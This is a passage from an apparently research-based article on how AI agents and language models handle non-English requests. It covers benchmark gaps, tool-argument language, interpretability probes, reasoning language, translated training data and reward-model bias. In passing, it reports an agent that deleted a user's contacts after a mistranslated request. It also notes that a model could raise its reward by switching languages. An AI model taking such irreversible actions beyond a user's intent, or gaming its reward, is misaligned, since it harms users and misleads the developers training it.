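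Counting the best of three attempts overstates how well the agents would do in practice, since a user whose contacts are gone doesn't get a second attempt. On a single attempt, Claude's gap was 14.0 points instead of 9.1. When all three attempts had to succeed, it was 17.5. Claude can usually find the solution in other languages, but less reliably than in English.

Every agent scored lowest on the ambiguity tasks, both in English and in other languages. Agents are bad at knowing when to ask for clarification, and working in another language makes them worse at it. On a single attempt, Claude solved 58% of these tasks in English and an average of about 41% in the other languages. But switching from English didn't hurt this skill much more than others. On the best-of-three measure, Claude lost 11.9 points on ambiguity tasks and 12.6 on search tasks.

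Caciolai and colleagues also tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and found that the gap, in percentage points, widened with scale. The smallest model solved 17.8% of tasks in English on a single attempt, 8.1 points more than its average in the other languages. The largest solved 31.6% in English, and its gap was 12.7 points. As a share of the English score, the gap narrowed slightly, from about 45% to about 40%, but using a larger model of the same family didn't remove it.

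Giving Claude more room to reason in Italian, Japanese and Turkish didn't remove the gap either, though the average shrank from 9.2 to 7.8 points. The gap on adaptability tasks disappeared, but execution scores in Japanese stayed 19 points below English.

### More reading, fewer changes

An agent's actions are either reads, such as searching a catalogue or opening an email, or writes, which change something. Caciolai and colleagues found that writes made up a smaller share of each of three agents' actions in languages other than English. The share fell from 32.1% to 29.9% for Claude, from 30.5% to 28.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 29.3% to 28.0% for Kimi. The researchers describe this as a more hesitant strategy and a sign of poorer comprehension.

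The shift is small, and the extra checking doesn't seem to have helped, though a little of it could be sensible in an unfamiliar language. GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more tool calls in other languages than in English, but the extra calls were about as common on tasks it failed as on those it solved. Claude, by contrast, made 11 fewer calls on average on tasks where it did worse than in English, as if it had stopped early.

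In the contact deletion, the agent did too much rather than hesitating. Averages can hide a few such cases among many runs in which the agent did too little.

The checks that agents failed also suggest that the agents had trouble carrying out tasks. Claude's overall failure rate rose by 17.0 points outside English. Of that increase, 10.6 points came from runs that first failed because the agent made the wrong number of changes, and 6.2 came from runs that first failed because the judge rejected the agent's text. Failures on quantities, or on details such as who should attend a meeting, hardly increased.

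Some of those miscounts wouldn't bother a user. An agent told in Indonesian to save 13 apartments saved one twice. The final list was correct, but the program counted 14 actions and failed the run. Agents also failed this way when they left a guest off a calendar event, noticed the mistake, deleted the event and recreated it correctly.

### The agent, the translation or the checker?

To divide up Claude's failures between the agent, the translation and the checker, Caciolai and colleagues had a model compare failing runs with successful English runs of the same task. They sorted the tasks by whether Claude ever succeeded in the other language:

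| | Agent | Translation | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it never solved in that language | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Tasks it solved on some attempts | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Both, weighted by number of failing runs | 55% | 35% | 10% |

The order reverses between the first row and the last because a mistranslation is there every time the agent reads the request and tends to spoil every attempt, while a slip by the agent may happen on one attempt and not on the next. Total collapses are the easiest failures to spot, so a researcher who studied only those would conclude that translation was the main cause.

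The figures imply that the total collapses supplied about 47% of the failing runs. The agent's share is then roughly

0.47 × 33% + 0.53 × 75% ≈ 55%

In the "titles" task, the translator turned event titles into job titles. Claude solved the task on all three attempts in English and on none in Spanish, Mandarin or Japanese.

The results are less clear for the task about cities the user "booked a cab to". All nine attempts in Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian failed, and in those languages the translator had dropped the "to". The Spanish version kept a word for "to" but attached it to *reservar*, "to reserve", which doesn't describe movement. Claude pointed out the ambiguity but still failed two of the three attempts. However, two of the three English attempts crashed for technical reasons, so the evidence that Claude can do the task in English comes from a single run.

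The split also depends on a rule that counts a failure against the translation if a translation error misled the agent, even if a more careful agent would have recovered. The "titles" failures and the contact deletion therefore both count against translation, although Claude got past the same "titles" mistranslation in Indonesian and could have asked about the contacts. The agent's share also includes some of the harmless repeats and corrections that the program marked as failures. Caciolai and colleagues largely blame the measurement for these but don't report how many there were.

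Five linguists reviewed a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 128 of 140. Agreement was lowest in Japanese, at 15 of 22, where they changed the cause of several failures from the agent to the translation. The ranking of the three causes seems sound for this agent on this test, but the exact percentages are less certain than they appear. The researchers estimate that bad translation made only 6.4% of all task-and-language combinations impossible.

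These figures don't estimate how often a translation pipeline fails, because Meta translated the requests out of English, while a pipeline translates them into English. The agent in the test read the other language directly, on a phone full of text in that language. A pipeline would give the agent English, the language agents handle best, so it might avoid some of the failures that the researchers blamed on the agent. But the pipeline could also introduce added commitments, which this test can't detect. The agent might also have to match a Hindi speaker's translated request to emails and contacts that are still in Hindi.

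That kind of matching already caused problems on Meta's simulated phones. In Mandarin, Hindi and Japanese, some names appeared in Latin letters in one place and in the local script in another. These script problems contributed to failures in 88 of 939 scenarios, most often because Claude searched for only one form of a name while the tool had stored the other. In many cases, Claude had mentioned both forms in its reasoning but tried only one.

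### Which language does the tool expect?

To use a tool, a model writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and values called arguments. A request for a week's weather in New York becomes a call to a weather tool with "New York" as the location and 7 as the number of days. If the user writes in Chinese, the model has to decide whether to give the tool the city's Chinese name or its English one.

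Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, treat the Chinese name as an error. They took English requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, and translated them into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a language of Nigeria. The tools stayed in English, and a call passed only if its values matched the expected English ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, give the error rates for five of the models:

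| | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

All five models did better in Igbo than in Chinese, even though Igbo has by far the least training text of the three languages. This is because they often copied Chinese words straight into the call, but seldom Igbo ones. Their Igbo errors were more often misunderstandings of the request.

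In Chinese and Hindi, most of the models' wrong-language values had the right meaning. When Luo and colleagues translated everything in the request except the values, which they left in English, errors fell sharply, and some models did as well as they did with fully English requests. So these models had mostly recognised the user's intent and picked the right tool, but written a value the tool couldn't use.

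The researchers tried three fixes: telling the model to write values in English, translating the whole request into English first, and translating the values afterwards. All three reduced the errors in Chinese and Hindi, and translating the request first generally worked better than translating the values afterwards, because the translator could see the whole sentence. None of them brought scores back up to the English level, and in Igbo they helped little or made results worse.

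Part of the remaining gap comes from how the models' tool calls were scored. The researchers accepted "a large bed" as a fair translation of "queen-size bed" where a language had no closer term. A model that then used "a large bed" in its tool call was marked wrong, although nothing in the request indicated "queen-size". A real furniture search might have handled either phrase.

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) looks for the opposite mistake. Its rule is that values taken from the user's words should stay in the user's language unless the tool explicitly requires another. In one example, a Spanish speaker asks an assistant to add *pan sin gluten* to her order, and the model writes "gluten-free bread". The translation is accurate, but a shop with a Spanish catalogue may not find the product.

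The Amazon researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, an older model, on Spanish requests, and it kept the values in the right language in 52% of cases. They selected requests where language mattered, including some chosen because a model had already got them wrong, so the figure isn't a rate for ordinary use. Adding an instruction to preserve the user's language raised the figure to 60%, and training the model on correct examples raised it to 79%. In a second set of requests, the model chose the right language for 92% of values when the tool offered a fixed list of options, but for only 49% when it accepted free text.

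Both groups built their tests from the same Berkeley benchmark, but the tests can score the same answer in opposite ways when a tool doesn't state a language. Chauhan and colleagues mark *mañana* as the correct date when a Spanish speaker asks for a flight tomorrow. Under the rule in *Lost in Execution*, passing *mañana* to an English tool would be the kind of error the test was built to detect.

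Neither rule can be right for every call. If a weather service lists its cities in English, the model should send "New York" whatever language the user writes in, because she wants the forecast and never sees the argument. When a tool accepts either language, the right choice depends on the user's purpose. For example, if a Spanish speaker asks her assistant to put *pan sin gluten* on a shopping list, the list should probably say *pan sin gluten* if she does the shopping, but "gluten-free bread" is more useful if her English flatmate does. The request and the tool are the same in both cases, so the model needs to know who will read the list.

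A translation pipeline takes much of this choice away from the model. That would work for the weather service, because the city name arrives in English. But the model would also receive "gluten-free bread" for the shopping list, regardless of who would read the list. It could only try to recover the user's own wording by translating back, which might not produce the same phrase.

### When the tools are in the user's language too

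*BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in environments that matched the user's language. It adapted 699 tasks, including food orders, travel plans and customer service, to 23 languages, translating the tool descriptions and databases along with the requests. Five models, newer than most of Meta's seven, still did worse in low-resource languages. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 51.3% of single attempts in high-resource languages and 44.8% in low-resource ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 45.9% to 36.4%. Poorer translations may explain some of the drop, since their average quality rating was 4.28 out of 5 for high-resource languages and 3.91 for low-resource ones. These ratings aren't strictly comparable, because people rated the high-resource translations and a model rated the low-resource ones.

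Kuang and colleagues then had a model label the main error in each of 1,600 failed runs in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Explicit language errors, such as an argument in the wrong language, made up only 3% to 5% of each model's failures. In *Lost in Execution*, by contrast, wrong-language values were the leading cause of failure in Chinese. The difference is most likely due to the tools, since a Tamil value causes no trouble if the tool is also in Tamil. Kuang and colleagues' tasks were also longer, which gave agents many other ways to fail. The 3% to 5% also leaves out some failures that began with language, because a run in which the agent misread a Tamil request could be labeled as faulty reasoning.

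Evidence from tool sets that mix languages fits this explanation. In an experiment in *SEATauBench* (2026), the average success rate was 0.68 when all the tool descriptions were in English and 0.55 when some were in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian or Chinese. Most of the loss appeared with the first added language.

Outright wrong answers made up a smaller share of failures in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese, while tool-use mistakes and unproductive loops made up a larger share. When planning purchases from a product catalogue in low-resource languages, agents made 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tool calls as in English. The number hardly changed for food orders and similar services. Kuang and colleagues suspect that a search in a low-resource language often fails to match the catalogue's wording, so the agent has to rephrase it and search again.

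They also checked whether agents wrote to the user in her own language. In a sample of 2,000 runs in which an agent had switched to another language, 91.2% of the switches were to English.

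## Do multilingual models translate internally, and is intent lost there too?

When a model reads a Tamil request directly, no separate translator can lose part of it. But the model may still do some of its work in English, just as Kuang and colleagues' agents mostly switched to English when they stopped using the user's language. Researchers have looked for English in the calculations a model makes before it produces each word, and in the reasoning many newer models write out before they answer.

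### The logit lens

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, it represents the preceding text as long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers. After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the numbers into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary.

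The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that last step early. If h is the list of numbers leaving a middle layer and W is the model's unembedding table, the lens computes

p = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here norm rescales the list, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities show which token would be most likely if the model stopped at that layer.

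The current debate began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Chris Wendler and colleagues, 2024), which applied the lens to Meta's Llama 2 while it handled text in other languages. According to *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026), the middle layers gave more probability to English tokens than to those in the prompt's language, and the model switched to the right language only in its final layers.

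Wendler's team looked at single tokens, while Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat. Its middle layers showed the English words *water*, *lake* and *sun* before it wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. They showed no English before grammatical words such as *du* and *le*.

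Schut and colleagues had four models write 720 sentences each and checked how often a word's English equivalent appeared before the word itself. The figures are cleanest for Mandarin, because it shares no spellings with English. In Mandarin, the share ranged from 71% of words for Google's Gemma 2 27B, which was trained mainly on English, to 41% for Cohere's Aya 23 35B, trained on 23 languages.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether the English representations affect what the models write. They used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that push a model towards a topic when added to a middle layer. To make one for love, they could subtract the model's numbers for "hate" from its numbers for "love". Vectors made from English text generally steered the models better than vectors made from the language the models were writing in. They conclude that the models make their key decisions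 in a space shaped by English.

### The right answer in the wrong language

A model that works out an answer before translating it into the user's language could get the answer right and still fail to express it. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this explains much of the poor text models produce in low-resource languages.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B and the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 words in Spanish, Hindi or Telugu and asked for translations into 36 languages. Using the logit lens, they counted a word as solved if the right concept appeared in a middle layer in any language except the original. They then calculated how much of the failure came from the last step:

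share of failures due to expression = (% solved in a middle layer − % right at the end) / % wrong at the end

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 words in a middle layer but gets only 30 right at the end (the numbers are invented). Then 50 of its 70 failures, or 71%, are failures of expression, where the model solved the word but still gave a wrong answer. In the experiment, these made up more than half of all failures in 78% of language pairs for Llama and 65% for Aya. They made up 91.1% of Llama's failures when translating from Spanish into Marathi.

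The calculation probably overstates the problem, because the middle layers have many chances to be right, in dozens of languages, while the final answer has only one. The task was also far simpler than carrying out a request. Still, Llama's 70-billion-parameter version solved about as many words in its middle layers as the small one and expressed more of them correctly, as we would expect under the hypothesis if larger models are better at the last step.

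A Marathi speaker can get a garbled answer for this reason even though the model interpreted the question correctly. The Telugu results are more worrying for intent, because Aya found the right concept for only 25.3% of Telugu words, compared with 84.6% of Spanish ones. Most of the Telugu failures therefore happened before Aya had the right concept to express.

### Copying the English version into a failed run

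The logit lens shows what a middle layer contains, but not whether the final answer depends on it. Activation patching tests that by changing the numbers. Ravisankar and colleagues used it on multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English and wrongly in another language:

1. Run the English question and save the numbers at one layer, for one position near the end of the text.
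2. Run the same question in Italian, and replace the numbers at the same layer and position with the saved English ones.
3. Let the Italian run continue, and see whether the answer is now correct.

The saved numbers might contain only "the answer is B", so as a control the researchers also patched in numbers from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter.

The Italian test had 148 reading-comprehension questions, all of which the model had answered wrong. Patching at layer 14 corrected about 102 of them (68.9%). For about 61 of the 148 (41.2%), only a patch from the matching English question worked. A patch from an unrelated question corrected the other 41 or so just as well, so without this control the researchers would have greatly overestimated the role of meaning.

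The 61 questions show that the model could have answered correctly if its Italian run had built the same representation as its English run, but not that it misread the Italian. By layer 14 of the English run, the model may already have worked out the content of the right answer, and the patch would copy that into the Italian run too. The result would then look the same whether the model had misunderstood the Italian question or had understood it but picked the wrong passage.

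### Translation, or concepts that lie near English?

The model might translate a request into something like English, work on it in that form and translate the answer back. Or it might work with concepts shared by all its languages. In that case, English words show up under the lens because they are the nearest words to those concepts, which the model learned mostly from English text.

Wendler's team preferred the second explanation, and a later patching study by Clément Dumas and colleagues supported it. Schut and colleagues disagree. They argue that if the concepts were neutral between languages, steering vectors from any language should work about equally well, and the English ones worked best. But that result rules out only a perfectly neutral space. We would expect the same result if the concepts were shared but the model had learned them best in English.

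Other findings fit the idea that models use shared concepts better than the idea that they translate into English. In Bafna and colleagues' test, English accounted for only 48.5% of the correct answers in Llama's middle layers and 30.7% in Aya's. The rest were in other languages, most of them with plenty of training text. The internal language also seems to depend on the training data. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that LLM-jp, a model trained on Japanese and English, leans towards Japanese. In its own experiments, models that kept to one internal language didn't always do better.

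The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same middle-layer numbers. One was the ordinary logit lens, and another was a "tuned" lens, which first corrects for the difference between middle and final layers. The third compared the numbers with each language's typical pattern to find the closest match, without using words. The ordinary lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the task.

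English was also a stronger competitor in Llama 2 than in two more multilingual models, Aya 23 and Apertus. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so they can't say which method is right. The tuned lens may also bias the estimate towards the language of the model's final output.

English does seem to have some real role, though. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used both the logit lens and patching and found that middle layers lean towards English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet before shifting to the target language. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic letters had at most 10% of the probability up to layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% by layer 33.

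A translator that writes "contact" has added a commitment to the singular, but the numbers inside a model can represent the idea without specifying how many contacts there are. The lens would still print "contact" or "contacts", because it can only print tokens. So an English word under the lens doesn't show that the model has made the choices English grammar requires. The experiments tested words, facts and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether details such as singular or plural survive inside the model. They also required access to the model's internal numbers, which outside researchers don't have for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

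### When the reasoning is in English

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often in English whatever language the user speaks. Skorobogat and colleagues found that, on questions about regional knowledge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7 answered in the user's language 87% to 100% of the time, depending on the language, but reasoned in English 92% to 100% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reasoned in English 91% to 99% of the time. MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reasoned in a mixture of languages.

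When a model reasons in written English, it does have to choose between "contact" and "contacts", and it can also drop details from the prompt. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Swahili maths problem in which one orange is bad. Alibaba's small Qwen3 4B wrote in its English reasoning that the question was confusing, ignored the bad orange and got the wrong answer.

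To find out how often misreading was to blame, Kang and colleagues put a correct English translation of the problem at the start of the model's reasoning. The original problem stayed where it was. These are Qwen3 4B's scores on the easiest set of maths problems:

| Language of the problem | Original only | With correct English in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 95.2% |
| German | 88.0% | 89.6% |
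| Japanese | 85.3% | 91.5% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 87.7% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 88.0% |

The Swahili score nearly tripled, although the translation added nothing that a good reader of Swahili couldn't have got from the original. So the model could do the maths but mostly failed to understand the problem. The German score barely changed, so this kind of failure seems mainly to affect languages the model knows poorly. Across five models and ten languages, the better a model translated a language into English, the closer its maths scores in that language came to its best (correlation 0.95).

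Maths problems state everything the solver needs, so the experiment can't show what happens to hints or politeness. The added translations also came from the benchmark and were better than those a live translator might produce.

In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), Kang and Kim looked at wrong answers that came from misunderstanding the question. The models often expressed uncertainty about the meaning in their reasoning, then gave a confident final answer. A Swahili speaker would miss that uncertainty if the service hid the reasoning, or if she couldn't read the English it was written in.

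Developers can change the language a model reasons in. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model reliably reasons in a chosen language when its reasoning is started with a sentence in that language announcing that it will do so. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes earlier work that used training to move a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss of performance, though its own study of Japanese found some reversion. Kang and colleagues warn that forcing the language often lowers accuracy, but *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes reason better in the original language than in English.

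### Does an agent take the same steps in Hindi?

An agent that goes through English may also act differently. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave agents the same tasks in up to 41 languages and compared their steps instead of their answers. The agents had five tools: Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish.

To compare two runs, the researchers counted the steps that match in order, doubled that number and divided it by the total number of steps in both runs. If the English run is Search, Summarize, Finish and the Hindi run is Translate, Search, Finish, then Search and Finish match, and the similarity is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) ≈ 0.67.

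That number means little alone, because a model may not repeat its own steps even when it gets the same task twice in one language. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran everything twice and defined policy retention as

retention = similarity across languages / similarity within one language

For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the average similarity was 0.6424 across languages and 0.9005 within one. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.713, so the model was about 71% as consistent across languages as within one. The published figure is 70.9% because the final calculation weights the six sets of tasks differently.

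| | Within one language | Across languages | Retention, greedy | Retention, with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 | 0.68 | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.90 | 0.64 | 70.9% | 85.5% |
| Sarvam-M | 0.86 | 0.62 | 70.8% | 92.2% |

The narrow range of 71% to 73% holds only for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. With some randomness, as in many chatbots, retention looks better, but mainly because the model becomes less consistent within each language. The within-language consistency of Sarvam-M, an Indian model, fell from 0.86 to 0.63, while its similarity across languages hardly changed. Two smaller models fell outside the range even with greedy decoding, one above it and one below.

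The 71% to 73% figure also overstates retention, because with only five tools, the steps for two unrelated tasks already have an average similarity of about 0.56. After correcting for that, Mukherjee and colleagues put retention at 15% to 18%. The raw figure is useful for comparing these models, but it doesn't mean that 71% of the behaviour stays the same.

Much of the difference came from the use of English. Translate was the most-used tool in all five sets of tasks that the researchers adapted from existing benchmarks, and the models wrote almost all their reasoning in Latin letters, even for tasks in Hindi or Tamil. The instructions encouraged this because they were in English, told the agent to use tools instead of answering directly, and described the Translate tool as one that translates text "to English". An agent without those instructions might translate less.

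When the researchers removed the Translate tool and adjusted for run length, the steps became less similar across languages in four of the six sets of tasks for three of the models. Similarity fell in only one set for Sarvam-M, which had used the tool least. Without the adjustment, the steps looked more alike, but only because the runs were shorter. Qwen3 and Llama mostly replaced translating with summarising, which also gets the task into English.

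Telling the models to reason in the language of the task had almost no effect. On tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma wrote any of its reasoning in a non-Latin script in only 0.79% of runs, and Sarvam-M in 0.08%. The test covered only these two models and would have missed Hindi typed in Latin letters. But if these figures are roughly right, a developer who wants a model to reason in Hindi would probably do better to start its reasoning in Hindi than to ask for it.

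The researchers recorded the agents' tool calls without running them, so no search returned results and no mistake had consequences. An agent can also reach the same answer through different steps, and in a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was lower where the steps were more alike. The practical risk is that a developer who tests the agent in English will never see errors in the translation step, because they affect only users of other languages.

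### Information that is discarded and information that goes unused

When a translation pipeline drops the "not" from the farmer's pension request, the model receives only the English, so even a better model would cancel the application. A multilingual model might drop the same "not" in its English reasoning, but the farmer's Hindi message is still in its input. It can draw on that message as well as the English for each new word it writes, so it could still notice the "not" before acting. If it cancels the application anyway, it has failed to use information it still had.

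That doesn't make the multilingual model better for this farmer today. Qwen3 4B received the Swahili problems in full and still got most of them wrong. A pipeline with a good Swahili translator would have served those users better. But a developer can replace the multilingual model with one that reads Swahili well, or have it check its English reasoning against the original message before it acts. To recover intent lost in a pipeline, the developer would have to change the translator or give the model the original message.

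A multilingual agent can also discard the user's original wording. For example, it might read a Mandarin request to delete a contact, write "delete the user's US contacts" in its notes, and pass only the notes to a second agent that manages the address book. Like a model in a translation pipeline, the second agent can't see the original request, even though the system has no separate translator.

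## Does a multilingual model follow intent better than a translation pipeline?

How well a multilingual model uses the farmer's Hindi message depends largely on how its developer trained it to follow instructions in Hindi. Much of that training data is translated from English, so even a service that uses direct prompting may depend on a translator's earlier work.

### Translation errors in the training data

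After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text but doesn't reliably do what people ask. Developers then train it on instruction data, which consists of requests paired with good answers. Many also use preference data, in which each prompt has two answers and a label marking the better one.

For most languages, little of either exists. *Multi-SFT* (2026) describes a careful process in which a linguist for each language wrote the instructions for the translating model, and a second reviewer judged samples blind until the quality was good enough. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) added machine-translated instructions because there was too little native Wolof text, and native speakers checked a random sample.

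Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *EuroAlpaca*, examined what machine translation does to such data, using 51,760 English examples. Most had an instruction and an answer, and some also had a text to work on. A Gemma model, corrected by some fixed rules, classified only 54.0% as safe to translate whole. Another 24.6% had at least one part that had to stay as it was, such as computer code, and the remaining 21.4% had to be rebuilt in the new language. For example, if the exercise is to find the grammar mistake in a sentence, the translation may correct the mistake. If the instruction is to write exactly ten words, the translated answer may have eight.

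A model trained on the second example learns that eight words are acceptable when someone asks for ten. An error in the training data can affect everyone who writes to the model in that language, whereas a translation error in a pipeline affects only one request.

To measure the damage, Sant and colleagues gave four small models extra training in 50 European languages, with a separate copy of the model for each language and each version of the data. These are the averages:

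| Extra training data | Similarity to reference answers | Verifiable instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 30.9% |
| Everything machine-translated | 0.203 | 21.7% |
| Unsafe examples protected or rebuilt | 0.207 | 31.2% |
| The same, after a final check and edit | 0.223 | 34.9% |

Machine-translated data made the models' answers more similar to the reference answers, but the models followed almost a third fewer instructions. A developer who measured only similarity would have chosen a model that was worse at following instructions.

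A small translation model produced the machine-translated version, while the much larger Gemma rebuilt and edited examples in the other two, so some of the gain may come from Gemma's better writing. But the small model still translated nearly four-fifths of the examples in the third row, so better writing probably doesn't explain the whole recovery. Bactrian-X, an older dataset in which the prompts are translated but a model writes the answers directly in the target language, did slightly better than EuroAlpaca in the 20 languages they share, at 40.1% against 38.5%. This suggests that the translated answers cause much of the harm.

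A perfectly translated prompt can also be something only an English speaker would ask. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) translated English users' prompts into 12 languages and had a model rewrite them. In their example, the first rewrite of a German prompt about Thanksgiving dishes uses the German word for a harvest festival, and the second changes the holiday to Christmas.

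They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version. Making the prompts sound natural barely changed the maths score, from 56.2% to 56.5%, but in creative writing a judge model preferred the resulting model to the one trained on plain translations 63.8% of the time. Adapting the prompts to the local culture raised the maths score to 66.0%. It isn't obvious why setting a question at Christmas would help with arithmetic, so the rewriting may have improved the prompts in other ways too.

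All these prompts were still based on what people ask in English. A model trained on them would rarely see a Hindi speaker decline an invitation with "Let's see, I'll try", so it would have to learn that convention from ordinary Hindi text, some of which is also translated. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that much of the web text in less-resourced languages is machine-translated, and cites findings that instruction training on translated data weakens a model's preference for idiomatic language.

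### Reward models outside English

Preference data often goes into a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers. Developers then adjust the main model so that its answers earn higher scores. In the usual method, if r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

A reward model that misjudges Hindi answers would train the main model toward worse answers in Hindi. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested about two dozen reward models in 23 languages. Its English preference pairs were translated with Google Translate, then checked and filtered by people. A reward model passed an item if it scored the better answer higher, so guessing would give 50%.

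General language models used as judges did 3% worse on average in other languages than in English. The other types of reward model did over 8% worse, and the largest drop was more than 13%. Averaged over all the models, accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. URM, one of the better specialised models, lost 6.6 points on reasoning questions but 20.8 on chat, where the best answer depends more on what the user wanted. Some of the gap comes from the test's translations, since using Google's instead of a weaker system's raised scores by 1 to 3 points.

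Reward models have improved since then. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer ones, from Skywork and Alibaba, beat the original results. But a model that is accurate on pairs can still give some languages higher scores than others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that eight models gave to the same content in 23 languages and found that less-resourced languages tended to score higher. Among models that rated answers from 1 to 5, the difference between languages was about half a point, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and French and Italian near the bottom.

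The formula shows why the usual test misses this. If the model adds the same bonus to every Hindi answer, the bonus cancels out when the model compares two Hindi answers, but not when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. At one such cut-off, a Skywork model accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian versions, although it ranked pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

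Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe the test texts as professionally translated, but they are Gureja and colleagues' filtered machine translations. Machine translation might account for some of the difference in scores between English and the other languages. It wouldn't easily explain why French and Italian, which went through the same process, score so much lower than Hindi.

A developer who used one cut-off to filter training data would therefore keep more bad Hindi examples than bad French ones. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and learns from their scores, the bonus mostly cancels if every answer to a prompt is in the same language. If the model can choose its language, it could earn a higher score by switching.

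A program can check the answers to maths and logic puzzles, so the developer doesn't need a reward model. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters this way in 11 languages. A correct answer earned a reward, with a bonus for reasoning in a chosen language. Models rewarded for reasoning in English scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average than models rewarded for reasoning in the language of the prompt, and the advantage was larger in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali.

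Training in one language often helped in others. On the kinds of puzzles seen in training, Swahili scores rose by 32.2 points after training in Swahili and by 17.3 after training in English. But some combinations of model and training language caused severe losses elsewhere. Safety training also carries over unevenly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) found that English-only refusal training transferred well for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but less well for its 70-billion-parameter counterpart.

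Training on puzzles does little to teach a model what a Swahili speaker means by a hint, because a puzzle has the same right answer whoever asks it. This training also gives the developer a reason to have the model reason in English.

### Translating all, some or none of the prompt

A developer with a trained model still has to decide what language to prompt it in. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, made the most systematic comparison of the options. They divided a prompt into four parts: the instruction, the text to work on, any worked examples, and the output. Each part could be in English or the original language, which gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations with examples and 2³ = 8 without, or 24 in all. Direct prompting keeps everything in the original language, full pre-translation puts everything in English, and most of the other configurations are selective pre-translation.

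The tests covered 35 languages and four tasks, with about 11 languages per task and 250 examples per language. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. Selective pre-translation consistently beat both direct prompting and full pre-translation. In German question answering, for example, the best configuration scored 18% higher than direct prompting and 9% higher than full pre-translation.

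But the comparison sets the best of all the configurations against two of those same configurations, so selective pre-translation could only win or tie. In Vietnamese, Romanian and Greek question answering, the best configuration had no advantage over direct prompting.

Luck also favours the best of many attempts. Take natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which had 12 configurations. Suppose all 12 were equally good, with a true accuracy of 65%. On 250 examples, a score typically strays from the truth by about

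√(0.65 × 0.35 / 250) ≈ 3.0 points

The highest of 12 independent scores would then be about 4.9 points too high on average, a relative gain of 7.6%. The reported gains over full pre-translation in Bulgarian, German, Hindi and Turkish were about 8%. The configurations used the same examples, so their random errors were partly shared and the effect would be smaller, but gains of about 8% are still weak evidence. A fairer test would choose the configuration on one set of examples and score it on another.

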